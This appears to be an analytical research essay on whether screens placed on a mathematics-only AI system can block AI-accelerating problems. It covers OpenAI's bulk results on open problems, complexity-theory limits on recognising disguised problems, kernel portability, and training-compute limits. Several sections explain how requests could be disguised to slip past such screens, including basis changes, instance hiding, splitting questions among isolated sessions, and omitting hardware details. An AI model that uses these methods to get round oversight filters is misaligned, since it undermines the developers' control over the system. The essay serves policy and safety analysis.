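People would also change what they submit in response to the threshold. Suppose 100 statisticians and meteorologists want a faster way to compute Nadaraya–Watson weighted averages. Nobody in AI asks for one, so the screen allows their text. Once the screen starts blocking attention, the 90 AI engineers can submit the statisticians' problem instead, with the small adjustment for keys of different lengths. They then account for 90 of 190 requests, or 47%, well above the 20% at which blocking becomes worthwhile when h is 4 and c is 1, so the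 screen should block everyone, including the statisticians.

A screen based only on the text of requests cannot measure that change, since the new requests look just like the old ones. Somebody would have to find out what people did with the answers and update the probabilities. The threshold reply works best for problems with distinctive AI content and little demand from anyone else. For general mathematics, the screen either lets through valuable help for AI or blocks many harmless requests. Somebody would have to measure how many it would block in practice.

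### Four thousand open problems

A mathematics-only system might receive problems in bulk. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave about 4,000 major open problems to the internal model behind its October 2026 release, and the model produced results on 372 of them. Of these, 63% were full solutions and 27% settled special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

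A threshold screen would have needed two estimates for every problem before anyone had an answer. An expert who spent an hour on each would need 4,000 hours, or about two working years.

Many of the problems would be easy to judge. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in theoretical computer science and related fields, includes a proof that five colours aren't enough to colour the plane so that any two points exactly one unit apart have different colours. Another result concerns "Snaky", a six-square shape that a player tries to build in a relative of noughts and crosses. Both results are very unlikely to speed up AI.

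The same catalogue lists a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, and a method for scheduling jobs on three identical machines. Fourier transforms are useful in medical imaging, audio and some neural networks. The best known running time had stayed at n log n. The new result goes below that, but the method may not save time at realistic input sizes. The three-machine scheduling problem resembles planning a training pipeline, though large training runs use thousands of machines.

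The problem most likely to trigger a screen is the exponent of matrix multiplication. Blocking the question would have done almost nothing to slow AI, since the algorithm with exponent 9/4 has no practical use, but it would have deprived mathematicians of the answer to what Maier calls one of the central open questions in algebraic complexity for more than fifty years. They took up the result quickly, and three weeks after its release Shpilka (2026) had published an account of the proof, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

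Screening the problem also couldn't have revealed which way the answer would go. In November OpenAI followed the upper bound, which provides an algorithm, with a 111-page proof that no method has an exponent below 9/4. The question "what is the exponent?" covers both results.

At this scale, even a low error rate also produces many mistakes. Suppose 40 of the 4,000 problems could speed up AI, and a screen catches 36 of them while wrongly blocking 5% of the rest. It would block 198 harmless problems, more than five for every one it rightly catches. Nobody outside OpenAI can replace these invented figures with real ones, because a screen would have received the prompts, and OpenAI published those for only ten of the proofs.

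### A cryptography question that produced a matrix algorithm

Another result from October 2026 is harder to assess. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to 0, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists had long assumed that nobody could lower either exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

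The direct saving is tiny. For a million numbers, n² is about 1% larger than n^1.9992. Halving the work would take a list of around 10³⁷⁶ numbers, even ignoring the constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe as enormous. On these figures, the estimated importance for AI would be close to zero.

But both improvements come from a new way to multiply a tall, thin N × D matrix by a short, wide D × N one when only some of the N² entries in the result are needed. Computing those entries one at a time takes D multiplications each, while ordinary fast methods compute all N² entries.

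The new algorithm starts from an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, which computes two small matrix products at once with ten multiplications. Applying the identity repeatedly breaks a large product into a branching tree of smaller ones. The algorithm follows only the branches that lead to needed entries. Many entries share branches, so the total work can fall below one operation per entry of the full product. Earlier researchers had proved that a fast method for a problem of this kind would also speed up 3SUM and shortest paths, which they offered as evidence that no such method existed.

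The scores in attention are also the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one, QKᵀ, and some versions of attention need only a fraction of them. A screen built with a good knowledge of AI might therefore rate the new algorithm as important, even though it requires far longer texts than attention handles in practice. The main theorem requires N to be at least D¹⁸, which is about 3 × 10³² tokens with 64 entries per key. A more general version, with smaller savings, still needs about 10¹⁵ tokens.

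In 2023, Jan van den Brand, Zhao Song and Tianyi Zhou designed a method for updating attention when its inputs change, and proved that it was close to the best possible if a certain conjecture held. *Deja Vu* (2023), a paper on running language models with less computation, cites their work. The new algorithm refutes the conjecture for part of the range, so the proof no longer applies there. This removes a reason to think that nobody could improve on the existing method, though it doesn't make attention any faster. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also expect better exponents to follow, but nobody can yet say whether any of the improvements will be practical.

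A screen applied only to the problem could not have taken any of this into account. An Anthropic employee had given an internal Claude model open problems in the theory of cryptography. One was to check and improve some constructions whose security depends on how hard it is to find certain groups of points in a weighted graph. The model instead came up with the new algorithm, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. A second screen could have been applied to the answer, but it would have had to estimate how useful a new method would be for AI, with no record of how anyone had used it.

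## What do theorems say about recognising a restated problem?

Several theorems limit how well a screen can recognise known AI computations, even if it ignores their end use. Most of these theorems also limit how well someone can disguise a problem, because the solver must still be able to work with the disguised version.

### Working out what a program does

To recognise a problem posed as code, a filter has to determine what the code computes. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no procedure can do this for every program. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, such as "multiplies two matrices correctly", as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

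The proof uses a new program that first runs any chosen program and then multiplies two matrices. The new program multiplies the matrices correctly if the chosen program finishes, and otherwise never reaches that step. A screen that always recognised matrix multiplication would therefore reveal whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can do that.

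Rice's theorem rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A real filter can make some errors, for instance by blocking any code it can't classify. Compilers do something similar when they check that a program never adds a number to text, and they reject a few programs that would have run without trouble. The theorem's proof also relies on programs that may run forever, but a system that improves code has to run and score each candidate, so it needs a time limit anyway. The theorem doesn't apply to a tensor or a list of task durations, because neither is a program.

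Many kernels are simple enough to identify by running them. Suppose a program takes the 32 entries of two 4×4 matrices and only adds, subtracts and multiplies. Each output is then a polynomial in those entries. If an output differs from the corresponding entry of the matrix product, the difference is a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere. If that polynomial has degree d, it is zero at a random point with probability at most d/N, where N is the number of values each variable can take. With degree 2 and a million possible values, a single run on random inputs misses the difference with probability at most two in a million. The test uses only the program's inputs and outputs, so the names of the variables and the order of the steps don't affect it.

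Code with branches is harder to test because it can behave differently on rare inputs. A restatement may also change the program's inputs and outputs, in which case a direct comparison with the matrix product fails.

### Rewriting a problem as a logic formula

Many AI-accelerating problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a tensor decomposition with 22 terms or a schedule that finishes within 40 hours. Computer scientists call this class of problems NP. Some NP problems are NP-complete, meaning a computer can quickly rewrite any NP problem as one of them. One example is deciding whether some choice of true and false makes a logic formula true. Another is finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. So somebody could, in principle, look for a faster matrix algorithm by asking for a round trip through a network.

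The rewriting adds overhead, which is unusually easy to measure in *SAT Certificates for the Matrix-Multiplication Challenges over F2* (Palladinos, 2026). The best known method for multiplying two 3×3 matrices uses 23 multiplications. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, each of the 23 terms consists of three 3×3 matrices of bits, so a complete scheme has 23 × 27 = 621 bits. The terms must add up to the matrix multiplication tensor, which gives one equation for each of its 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 entries.

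A logic formula can contain only short conditions, such as "x is true or y is false". The standard translation therefore adds one new variable for every product of two bits (1,863 in all), one for every product of three (16,767), and ten per equation to split the long sums (7,290). The result has 26,541 variables and about 117,000 conditions.

Every solution of the equations is still a solution of the formula, but it is harder to find. Heule, Kauers and Seidl had published ten of these formulas as a challenge because general-purpose solvers struggled with them. Palladinos solved all ten by going back to the 621 original bits, and each search took at most 0.61 seconds. In a term u ⊗ v ⊗ w, changing one bit of u affects only the entries of the tensor where v and w both have a 1. The program uses this structure, which is hard to see in the long formula, to count immediately how many equations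 a change would repair and how many it would break.

The translation can also go wrong without anyone noticing. The same collection includes ten formulas that its designers expected to have no solution, but Palladinos found solutions to all ten. These existed because the formulas required certain bits to be 1 but didn't require others to be 0. The search started with known schemes and rearranged them using the symmetries of matrix multiplication. This approach only helps a solver that knows the formula represents matrix multiplication.

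Other translations would make the problem impossibly large. Grochow and Qiao (2019), in *Isomorphism problems for tensors, groups, and cubic forms*, compare two ways of treating matrices A and B as the same. They are equivalent if B = P⁻¹AQ for some invertible P and Q, and conjugate if this holds with P = Q. Equivalence depends only on a matrix's rank, so n × n matrices fall into n + 1 classes. Conjugacy divides them into at least 2ⁿ classes, even if the entries are only 0 and 1. Restating conjugacy of 40 × 40 matrices as equivalence, converting each matrix separately, would therefore take matrices with about a trillion rows.

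Even a compact translation can turn an easy problem into a hard one. *On the average-case complexity landscape for Tensor-Isomorphism-complete problems over finite fields* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a classic example with two network problems: finding a round trip that visits every point exactly once, and finding the largest group of points that are all connected to one another. A fast method for every case of one problem would yield a fast method for every case of the other. But if a coin toss decides whether each pair of points is connected, a computer can usually find a round trip quickly. The largest connected group in such a network has about 2 log₂ n points, and no known fast method finds one much larger than half that size. A solver given a round-trip problem rewritten as a question about connected groups loses this advantage unless it translates the problem back.

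A person who disguises a problem this way is therefore relying on the solver to recognise the problem. A solver that can work out that a formula describes matrix multiplication could probably also report this to a filter.

The screen could also keep a library of standard translations. Renumbering a formula's variables wouldn't hide it, because the pattern of which variables occur together stays the same. Comparing two such patterns means checking whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their points. Li and colleagues note that existing software does this easily in practice, and in 2016 László Babai found a method whose running time is only a little worse than polynomial in every case. But a problem can be written as a formula in many ways, and the library would need an entry for each.

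### Asking without revealing the question

Rewriting a problem leaves traces of the original. *On Hiding Information from an Oracle*, written by Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian in the 1980s, studies when someone can remove them all. In the paper's setting, A wants to know f(x) but can't compute it. B can compute f, and will return f(y) for any y that A sends. A tries to choose y so that A can work out f(x) from f(y) while B learns as little as possible about x.

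Some problems can be restated so that whoever solves them learns nothing about the original. For example, the successive powers of 2 leave the remainders 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1 after division by 11, and this pattern repeats every ten steps. Suppose A wants B's help finding which power gives 9, without revealing the 9. A picks a random number from 0 to 9, say 7, and multiplies 9 by 2⁷. The product leaves a remainder of 8, so A asks B which power gives 8. B answers 3. A subtracts 7 and gets −4, which is equivalent to 6 because the pattern repeats every ten steps, and 2⁶ = 64 does leave a remainder of 9. Because A chose the 7 at random, B was equally likely to receive any number from 1 to 10, so the 8 reveals nothing about the 9.

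The trick hides the numbers but not the type of problem, since B knows that A is asking about powers of 2. To hide the type as well, A needs a function f that covers many types, such as one that determines whether any given logic formula has a solution. Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian proved that if f is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, then no scheme can keep B from learning more than the length of x, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses at its third level.

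The polynomial hierarchy is a ladder of increasingly complicated questions. The first level asks whether a solution exists. The second asks whether there is a move that works against every reply, and each further level adds one more move or reply. A collapse at the third level would mean that the longer questions are no harder than those with three steps. Most complexity theorists think this very unlikely, although nobody has ruled it out. (The assumptions about 3SUM and shortest paths that fell in October 2026 concerned exact running times, so their failure says little about this one.)

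The original theorem applied only to schemes that leak nothing. In *Instance-Hiding Interactive Proofs*, Mu and Vasudevan extended the limit to schemes in which B proves the answer to A and may learn a negligible amount about x.

These results are of limited help to a screen. They show that B must learn more than the length of some problems, but what it learns could be unrelated to AI. They also allow B unlimited computing power, and an encrypted message may contain everything needed to reconstruct the original yet be unreadable to anyone with a real computer. A company could use homomorphic encryption to work on such a message, but it would have to agree to run its whole system in this very slow way, and a screen can refuse anything it can't read. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that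 for some language models no efficient filter outside the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Perfect hiding would also make a mathematics-only system much less useful. If B learns nothing about x except its length, B can't use anything special about x. In the example with powers of 2, B has to solve a randomly chosen case. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, point out that problems with this kind of hiding are about as hard on average as in the worst case. That is fine for a machine that carries out a fixed calculation, but a system that does research looks for symmetries, compares the problem with known theorems and tries simpler cases first, which it can't do if the problem's content is hidden.

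### Splitting a question among solvers

Donald Beaver and Joan Feigenbaum avoided the negative result by using several solvers that can't communicate. Feigenbaum and Fortnow state that every function of n bits has a scheme with n + 1 solvers in which no single solver learns anything except n.

A question with two bits needs three solvers. Suppose both bits are 1, and f is 1 only when both bits are 1. The polynomial x₁x₂ gives the same answers for bits but also accepts other numbers. A does all the arithmetic with remainders after division by 5, picks two random numbers, say 3 and 4, and uses them to draw a line through the secret point (1, 1):

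(1 + 3t, 1 + 4t)

Each solver receives the point for a different value of t and returns the product of its two coordinates.

| t | Point sent | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 4) | 3 |
| 3 | (0, 3) | 0 |

Along the line, the product is a polynomial of degree 2 in t, so three values determine it. At t = 0 it equals three times the first answer, minus three times the second, plus the third. This gives −9, which leaves a remainder of 1, so f is 1.

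Each solver is equally likely to receive any of the 25 possible pairs, so it learns nothing from the one it gets. But any two solvers can find the secret together, because two points determine the line. Twice (4, 0) minus (2, 4) is (6, −4), which becomes the secret (1, 1) after taking remainders. *Hiding Instances in Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (Beaver, Feigenbaum and Shoup, 1991) therefore requires the solvers to be physically separate. According to *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990), two solvers are enough for any yes-or-no question if they can't agree on a strategy beforehand.

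Nobody could use this scheme to hide a research problem from a mathematics-only system. The polynomial may need a term for every possible input, and there are about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs for a 1,000-bit question. The solvers also receive points such as (4, 0), which don't correspond to any real question because 4 isn't a bit, so a system that is good at proving theorems would have nothing to prove.

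Feigenbaum and Fortnow show that if the solvers accept only real questions of the original type, splitting fails for NP-complete problems, again unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses at the third level. Their proof covers questions that A prepares in advance, but not those that depend on earlier answers.

The example does suggest a weakness in how a company might run its system. If the company resets the system after every problem, its sessions are as isolated from each other as separate solvers. A screen that judges each submission alone has the same weakness, but one that kept a record of submissions could compare the pieces.

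### Matrix multiplication in another basis

A change of basis is a much more practical disguise, because it makes a tensor look different without making it larger. *On the complexity of isomorphism problems for tensors, groups, and polynomials V* (2026) calls two three-way arrays isomorphic if there are invertible matrices A, B and C, one changing the basis in each direction, that turn one array into the other.

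Isomorphic tensors have the same rank. If we treat u, v and w as lists of numbers, the change of basis turns each term u ⊗ v ⊗ w into Au ⊗ Bv ⊗ Cw, which is still a single term. A decomposition with 48 terms therefore still has 48 terms, and the inverse matrices convert it back. A person could submit the matrix multiplication tensor in an unfamiliar basis and translate the answer with very little work. AlphaTensor's searches in random bases already relied on this.

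Telling whether two arbitrary tensors are isomorphic seems very hard. The tensor for 4×4 matrices is a 16×16×16 block, and even if all the numbers are 0 or 1, there are about 3 × 10⁷⁶ possible changes of basis in each direction. In 2019 Grochow and Qiao reported that programs for an equivalent problem could handle 10×10×10 arrays but not 100×100×100 ones, although the larger arrays fill only a few megabytes. According to Li and colleagues, the best general methods still take exponential time in 2026, and *Beyond odd characteristic* (2026) notes that some of the leading ones don't work in arithmetic with only 0 and 1. Cryptographers have based a digital signature scheme, MEDS, on the difficulty of this problem.

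A screen has an easier task, because it only needs to compare the submission with one particular tensor. In *Randomized polynomial-time equivalence between determinant and trace-IMM equivalence tests*, Murthy, Nair and Saha (2020) connect this task to recognising a matrix algebra, which is a set of matrices closed under addition, multiplication and scaling by numbers.

We can see where the algebra comes from by cutting the 16×16×16 block into 16 slices, each a 16×16 matrix. In the original basis, with the rows and columns in a suitable order, any combination of slices has four copies of some 4×4 matrix along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Call such a combination D. The disguise mixes the slices with each other and multiplies all of them by the same unknown matrices P on the left and Q on the right, so the screen receives combinations of the form PDQ. It picks one that has an inverse, PD₀Q,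 and multiplies the others by that inverse:

(PDQ)(PD₀Q)⁻¹ = P(DD₀⁻¹)P⁻¹

The screen's new matrices no longer contain Q, and the remaining P and P⁻¹ cancel in the middle of every product. Multiplying two matrices with four equal blocks gives another of the same form, so the product of any two of the new matrices is again a combination of the same 16. For a random tensor this practically never happens, because combinations of 16 matrices fill only a 16-dimensional part of the 256-dimensional space of all 16×16 matrices.

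Computing all 256 products takes about a million multiplications, and checking them takes routine linear algebra. A laptop could do both in less than a second. The test also works in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, where about 31% of random combinations of the slices have an inverse.

Passing the test shows that the submission comes from some algebra with 16 dimensions. The screen still has to check that it is the algebra of all 4×4 matrices. Murthy and colleagues proved that this last task and the original one are equivalent, in the sense that a fast randomised method for either would give one for the other. How fast the known methods are depends on the number system:

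- For complex numbers, and for remainders after division by a large enough prime, there are efficient randomised methods. In the proof, "large enough" means more than about 255 million for 4×4 matrices, but Murthy and colleagues didn't try to lower this figure.
- For fractions, the known method has to factor whole numbers into primes, and is otherwise efficient if the size of the matrices has a fixed limit.

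Quaternions, a four-dimensional number system that programmers use to describe rotations, show what goes wrong with fractions. They form the same algebra as 2×2 matrices if we allow complex numbers, but not if we allow only fractions. A screen could avoid factoring by always allowing complex numbers. It would then misclassify a request for faster quaternion multiplication as one about matrices, but that seems a minor error.

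Murthy and colleagues' method needs only the values of the tensor's corresponding polynomial at chosen points, not the tensor itself as a table of numbers. A screen could therefore apply the method to submitted code by running the code. Researchers have found similar tests for determinants and several other well-known families of polynomials.

The theorem covers products of square matrices, but those in AI are often rectangular. *Towards automated generation of fast and accurate algorithms for recursive matrix multiplication* (2025) describes symmetries of the same kind for rectangular products, so a similar test may well be possible. Larger problems that contain a matrix product are a more serious gap. For example, matrix inversion isn't the multiplication tensor in another basis, so this test wouldn't find a request for a faster way to invert matrices.

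### Which disguises are worth using

In theory, a problem's appearance is easy to disguise, but there is little assurance that the disguise will work. Renaming variables and changing the basis leave the problem as easy to solve as before, but for matrix multiplication a well-designed screen can undo both changes. Translating the problem into a very different NP-complete problem hides more, but may make the solver fail. Perfect hiding from a single solver is almost certainly impossible for a broad class of problems, and the schemes that use several solvers require calculations that nobody could carry out.

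The restatements most useful for AI don't need any of these disguises. The Muon polynomials, the weighted averages in attention and the division of experts into equal loads are standard problems in other fields, and a screen could recognise each by looking it up. But it can only look up connections that somebody has already noticed. Sinkhorn's method for optimal transport was widely used for years before Ye and colleagues adapted an attention kernel to it in 2026, and a screen built earlier might not have recognised a faster transport program as a faster attention kernel.

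## How much AI research survives having its AI details removed?

Premise 1 of the case against problem-level screens is that some bottlenecks in AI have exact formal statements. Matrix multiplication, attention and pipeline schedules do, but people chose these examples because they are easy to restate formally. How many other bottlenecks have such statements depends mostly on what an evaluator has to do to score a candidate solution.

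### Proofs, timings and training runs

Some problems need only a proof or a count. To check a scheme that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, an evaluator adds up 48 terms for each of the tensor's 4,096 entries. That takes about 400,000 multiplications, which a laptop can do in roughly a thousandth of a second. The result is the same on every machine, and the check doesn't involve AI.

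A kernel's speed depends partly on data movement and the compiler, so the evaluator has to time each candidate on the actual chip.

Most other AI research needs a training run. Nobody can reliably calculate from a description of a new network how well it will predict text, so researchers train it and measure the result. This applies to architectures (the design of a network's layers), the choice of training data, and learning rules such as Muon. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this reliance on measurement as a distinctive feature of the field. AI researchers optimise the same metrics they use to judge their systems, so performance can improve without a mature theory to explain it.

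| Evaluator | Typical problems | Cost of one score | Details the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof or count | Tensor schemes, polynomials, simple schedules | Often under a second | None from AI |
| Timing | Kernels | Seconds or minutes | Array shapes, number format, chip |
| Training run | Architectures, data, learning rules | Minutes to months | Training program and data |

One project can need more than one kind of evaluator. A short calculation gives the worst-case error of the polynomials in Muon, but Amsel and colleagues had to train models to learn that more than six steps brought no further benefit. A system given only the mathematics could have kept improving the polynomials with no sign that the improvements had stopped helping the trained models.

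### What a kernel's description gives away

The fastest code for a kernel depends on the shapes of the arrays, the number format and the chip. One test in *KernelArc* (2026) specified all three. An AI agent had eight hours to speed up the multiplication of two 4,096×4,096 matrices in a 16-bit format on an Nvidia H100.

The shapes matter because kernels work on tiles. Tiles of 128 rows divide 4,096 rows exactly, but with 4,003 rows the last tile covers only 35 of them, so most of its work is wasted unless the kernel handles it separately.

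BF16, the 16-bit format in the KernelArc test, keeps only eight significant binary digits. It can store 256 and 258 but not 257. A program that starts at 0 and adds 1 a thousand times in this format gets stuck at 256, so kernels usually keep running totals in 32 bits. Formats with 8 or fewer bits also need scale factors, which the program has to choose, apply and later undo. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBenchX*, set five kernel-writing systems six tasks of this kind. None of the 30 results was correct, although some of the programs compiled. (Several of the systems had only one attempt at each task.)

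A problem stated for exact real numbers leaves all of this out, so its solution may be mathematically correct but slow or inaccurate on the chip.

AI research is easier for a filter to recognise when its AI details are left in. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang et al., 2026) includes the prompt for one of its kernel tasks. The prompt includes the chip's name, AMD's MI300X, and an explanation that the kernel multiplies each token by the weight matrix of its assigned expert. A keyword list would catch this easily. Someone could rename the function and delete the explanation, but the prompt would still contain the chip's name and the 16-bit format.

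Leaving out the chip's name might not hide it either. The H100 has 132 processors and reads its main memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, and a filter could identify the chip from those figures in a request. But that would show only that the user wants fast code for an accelerator, as did the researchers who used AlphaEvolve to speed up encryption on TPUs. The number format is probably a better clue, since 8-bit arithmetic is common in AI and unusual in engineering simulations.

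### Do the gains carry over?

A user might submit different shapes or a different chip and hope that the resulting kernel also works well for the real task. The evidence suggests that this is much easier with different shapes than with a different chip.

Younesian and colleagues had coding agents work on 196 kernel tasks, then tested each result on eight sets of inputs the agents hadn't seen. Some had awkward sizes such as 4,003, and others were very long and thin. When an agent had improved an existing kernel, its version stayed correct in 91% to 100% of the cases the original could handle. For kernels written in Triton, a widely used programming language for accelerators, the average speed-up changed by less than 10%. Kernels that agents wrote from scratch stayed correct in only 60% to 90% of cases, often because the agents had hard-coded particular sizes. Someone who starts from a reasonable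 kernel could therefore disguise the shapes with little loss of correctness or speed.

AlphaTensor's matrix multiplication algorithms lose more of their advantage on a different chip than on larger matrices. Fawzi and colleagues tuned one algorithm for a graphics processor and another for a TPU. On matrices with 8,192 rows, these ran 8.5% and 10.3% faster than standard multiplication on their intended devices, but only 2.8% and 4.4% faster when the researchers swapped the devices. Two rounds of Strassen's method, with no tuning, gain 4.3% on the graphics processor and 6.6% on the TPU, so the swap removed practically all the benefit of the search. On matrices with 20,480 rows, the algorithm tuned for the graphics processor ran 23.9% faster than standard multiplication on that device, compared with 21.3% for Strassen's method.

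Wang and colleagues ran the same kernels on six Nvidia graphics processors and compared each with PyTorch's own version. For a typical kernel, the speed-up on the best processor was 2.15 times the speed-up on the worst, and in one case it was 21.4 times. Part of this variation comes from PyTorch, whose code may also suit some processors better than others.

The differences can be larger between manufacturers. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) asked AI systems to write 110 kernels for each of six hardware platforms. With one language model, AutoKernel, an agent designed for such work, succeeded on 87% of the kernels for Nvidia's platform but only 25% for Iluvatar CoreX's. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote between 83% and 96% of the kernels correctly on every platform. On one anonymous platform, however, its correct kernels ran at 0.18 times the speed of the built-in versions,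 compared with 0.86 times on Nvidia's. Compilers and other software caused some of the failures. Because the systems wrote new kernels for each platform, the results show how hard it is to adapt to a chip rather than how well finished code transfers.

A request for a kernel loses a lot if it doesn't account for the chip, but the text doesn't have to mention the chip. Fawzi and colleagues tuned AlphaTensor for each of two devices through its score alone, so a filter reading the problem would have received the same array of numbers for both.

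### Limiting the feedback

A developer could respond by refusing to time anything. Because this restricts the system's feedback rather than the text of its problems, the developer doesn't have to recognise a disguised kernel or guess its purpose, and restating the problem doesn't bring the timings back.

Feedback greatly improves kernel writing. In Zang and colleagues' tests on 210 kernels, Opus 4.6 solved 41% with one attempt and no feedback, and 57% with five independent attempts. When it could compile, test and revise its code freely through Claude Code, it solved 87%.

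Those figures measure correctness, which a mathematics-only system could check without timing anything. Feedback on correctness alone seems to produce working kernels that are often slow. Wang and colleagues tracked an agent called GEAK over repeated rounds of repair. The share of correct kernels rose from 18.2% to 30.7%, but their average speed-up fell from 1.58 to 1.44 times. Newly repaired kernels were slower than those that had worked from the start. One kernel took three rounds to get right and then ran about 13 times slower than PyTorch's version.

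A user might replace the timing with a formula, such as the number of loads and saves in a pebble game, which would put the problem back in the proof-or-count group. This works when the formula accounts for most of the running time. But AlphaTensor's tuned algorithms run faster than two rounds of Strassen's method despite using more additions, so an evaluator that counted operations would have ranked them lower.

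The user could also time the answers on their own machine and submit the problem again with the results. That would restore some of the feedback, but a search that needs thousands of timings would then need thousands of submissions, which the developer could limit. A ban on timing would mainly burden people who need fast code for other purposes, such as physicists and video engineers. It also wouldn't stop work on tensor schemes, which need no timing.

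### Training as a mathematics problem

A training run is itself a program, so research that depends on training can also look like pure mathematics. Let P be a program that starts with a fixed list of numbers and reads a long list of integers. It adjusts the numbers millions of times according to a rule r, then prints how badly they predict a second list of integers. The problem could be:

> Find a rule r, at most 1,000 characters long, for which P(r) is less than 3.3.

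If every step of P is fixed, the statement "P(r) is less than 3.3" is either true or false for each r. The integers could stand for word fragments and the rule could be a replacement for Muon, but the problem can be stated without mentioning either. The same is true of architectures and data, so almost all research on training can formally be stated without its AI details.

The search is difficult because scoring each rule takes so much compute. Training a model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens of text takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, at six operations per weight for each token. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take three and a half days to score one rule and nearly ten years to score 1,000. Anyone with enough compute for this search already has enough for a serious research programme on training.

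A developer can rule out such problems by limiting how long an evaluator may run, without working out what P does. The program would also be hard to disguise at full size, because it would have to include or download billions of integers whose frequencies would resemble those of words in ordinary text.

The user could try a much smaller training run instead. That would help only if improvements at small scale predict what works at large scale.

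### Where the gains in training came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied which innovations made language models more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated the total improvement at about 22,000-fold, meaning the newer methods could reach the same performance with 1/22,000 of the computation.

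The study expresses each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and a new one needs C/f, the gain is f. Gundlach and colleagues first changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as its learning rule or the way it represents word order, and measured how much computation the model needed to reach a fixed error. Most changes gave a gain of less than two. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them overestimated the total. The product was 21.7 relative to an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, but the measured total was 7.9.

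That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, so the researchers tested whether some gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, all with fewer than 30 million weights. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. A gain that doubles with every tenfold increase in the computing budget would grow from 8-fold at 10¹⁶ operations to 512-fold at 10²².

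Gundlach and colleagues then extended the measured trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the table gives their shares on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
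| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Better training data, which the study didn't test, may account for some of the difference. The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation from very small models. The general conclusion is more reliable than the exact numbers, because the transformer and the new balance still accounted for most of the total when the researchers changed the estimated difference in scaling by 25% in either direction.

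### Could a mathematics-only system have found them?

A user could not have arrived at the transformer by asking for a proof of a theorem. Statisticians had known the formula at the core of the attention mechanism since 1964, but no mathematical result implied that a network with many layers of it would predict text better than an LSTM. Instead, the user would have had to submit a training program like P and ask for changes that lowered its output.

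A small version of P might have shown that the transformer was better, since an 8-fold gain is easy to detect, but it would not have shown a gain of several hundred-fold. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even look worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. A search that scored each method with one small training run would discard these methods.

But the researchers discovered the transformer's growing advantage by comparing small runs of several sizes and measuring the trend. Their analysis starts at about 10¹⁶ operations, which an H100 at 40% of its peak speed could do in 25 seconds. A developer who allowed evaluators one minute on such a chip might therefore let through some useful research on architectures. Preventing this would require a much lower limit, which would also block many harmless simulations.

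The second change in the table, a better balance between model size and data, includes a problem that is easy to state formally. Suppose a model has N weights and trains on D tokens. Its error, apart from a part that no model can remove, is roughly

A/N^α + B/D^β

and training takes C = 6ND operations. For a fixed C, calculus shows that the error is smallest when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

If α and β are about equal, N and D should both grow in proportion to the square root of C. With 100 times as much computation, the model should be 10 times as large and train on 10 times as much text.

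A student could solve this in a few minutes. The hard part was finding A, B, α and β, which takes many training runs. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers put more of any extra computation into larger models and less into data. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this mistaken advice to testing only small models, leaving some weights out of the count, and using the same length of warm-up period at the start of training for every model. A mathematics-only system given those measurements would have solved the problem exactly, but with the wrong numbers.

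All the gains in the table come from research that depends on training runs. Kernels and schedules are missing because the study counts arithmetic operations. FlashAttention, for example, saves time without reducing the number of operations. So the table doesn't measure how much of all AI progress could have been stated generically. Still, better pipeline schedules and AlphaEvolve's kernel for Gemini each sped up training by less than 20%, far short of 352-fold.

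Large improvements in training methods also need a lot of computing power to be useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme model in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the computation available for training. In that model, even an excellent new method discovered by a mathematics-only system would do little for a developer with few chips.

### Who writes the clean statement?

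Defenders of screening can reply that anyone who can write a clean formal statement of an AI problem has already done most of the research. The balance between model size and data is a good example. Muon is another, because its polynomial problem matters only if pushing the singular values towards 1 speeds up training, and people had to train models to find that out.

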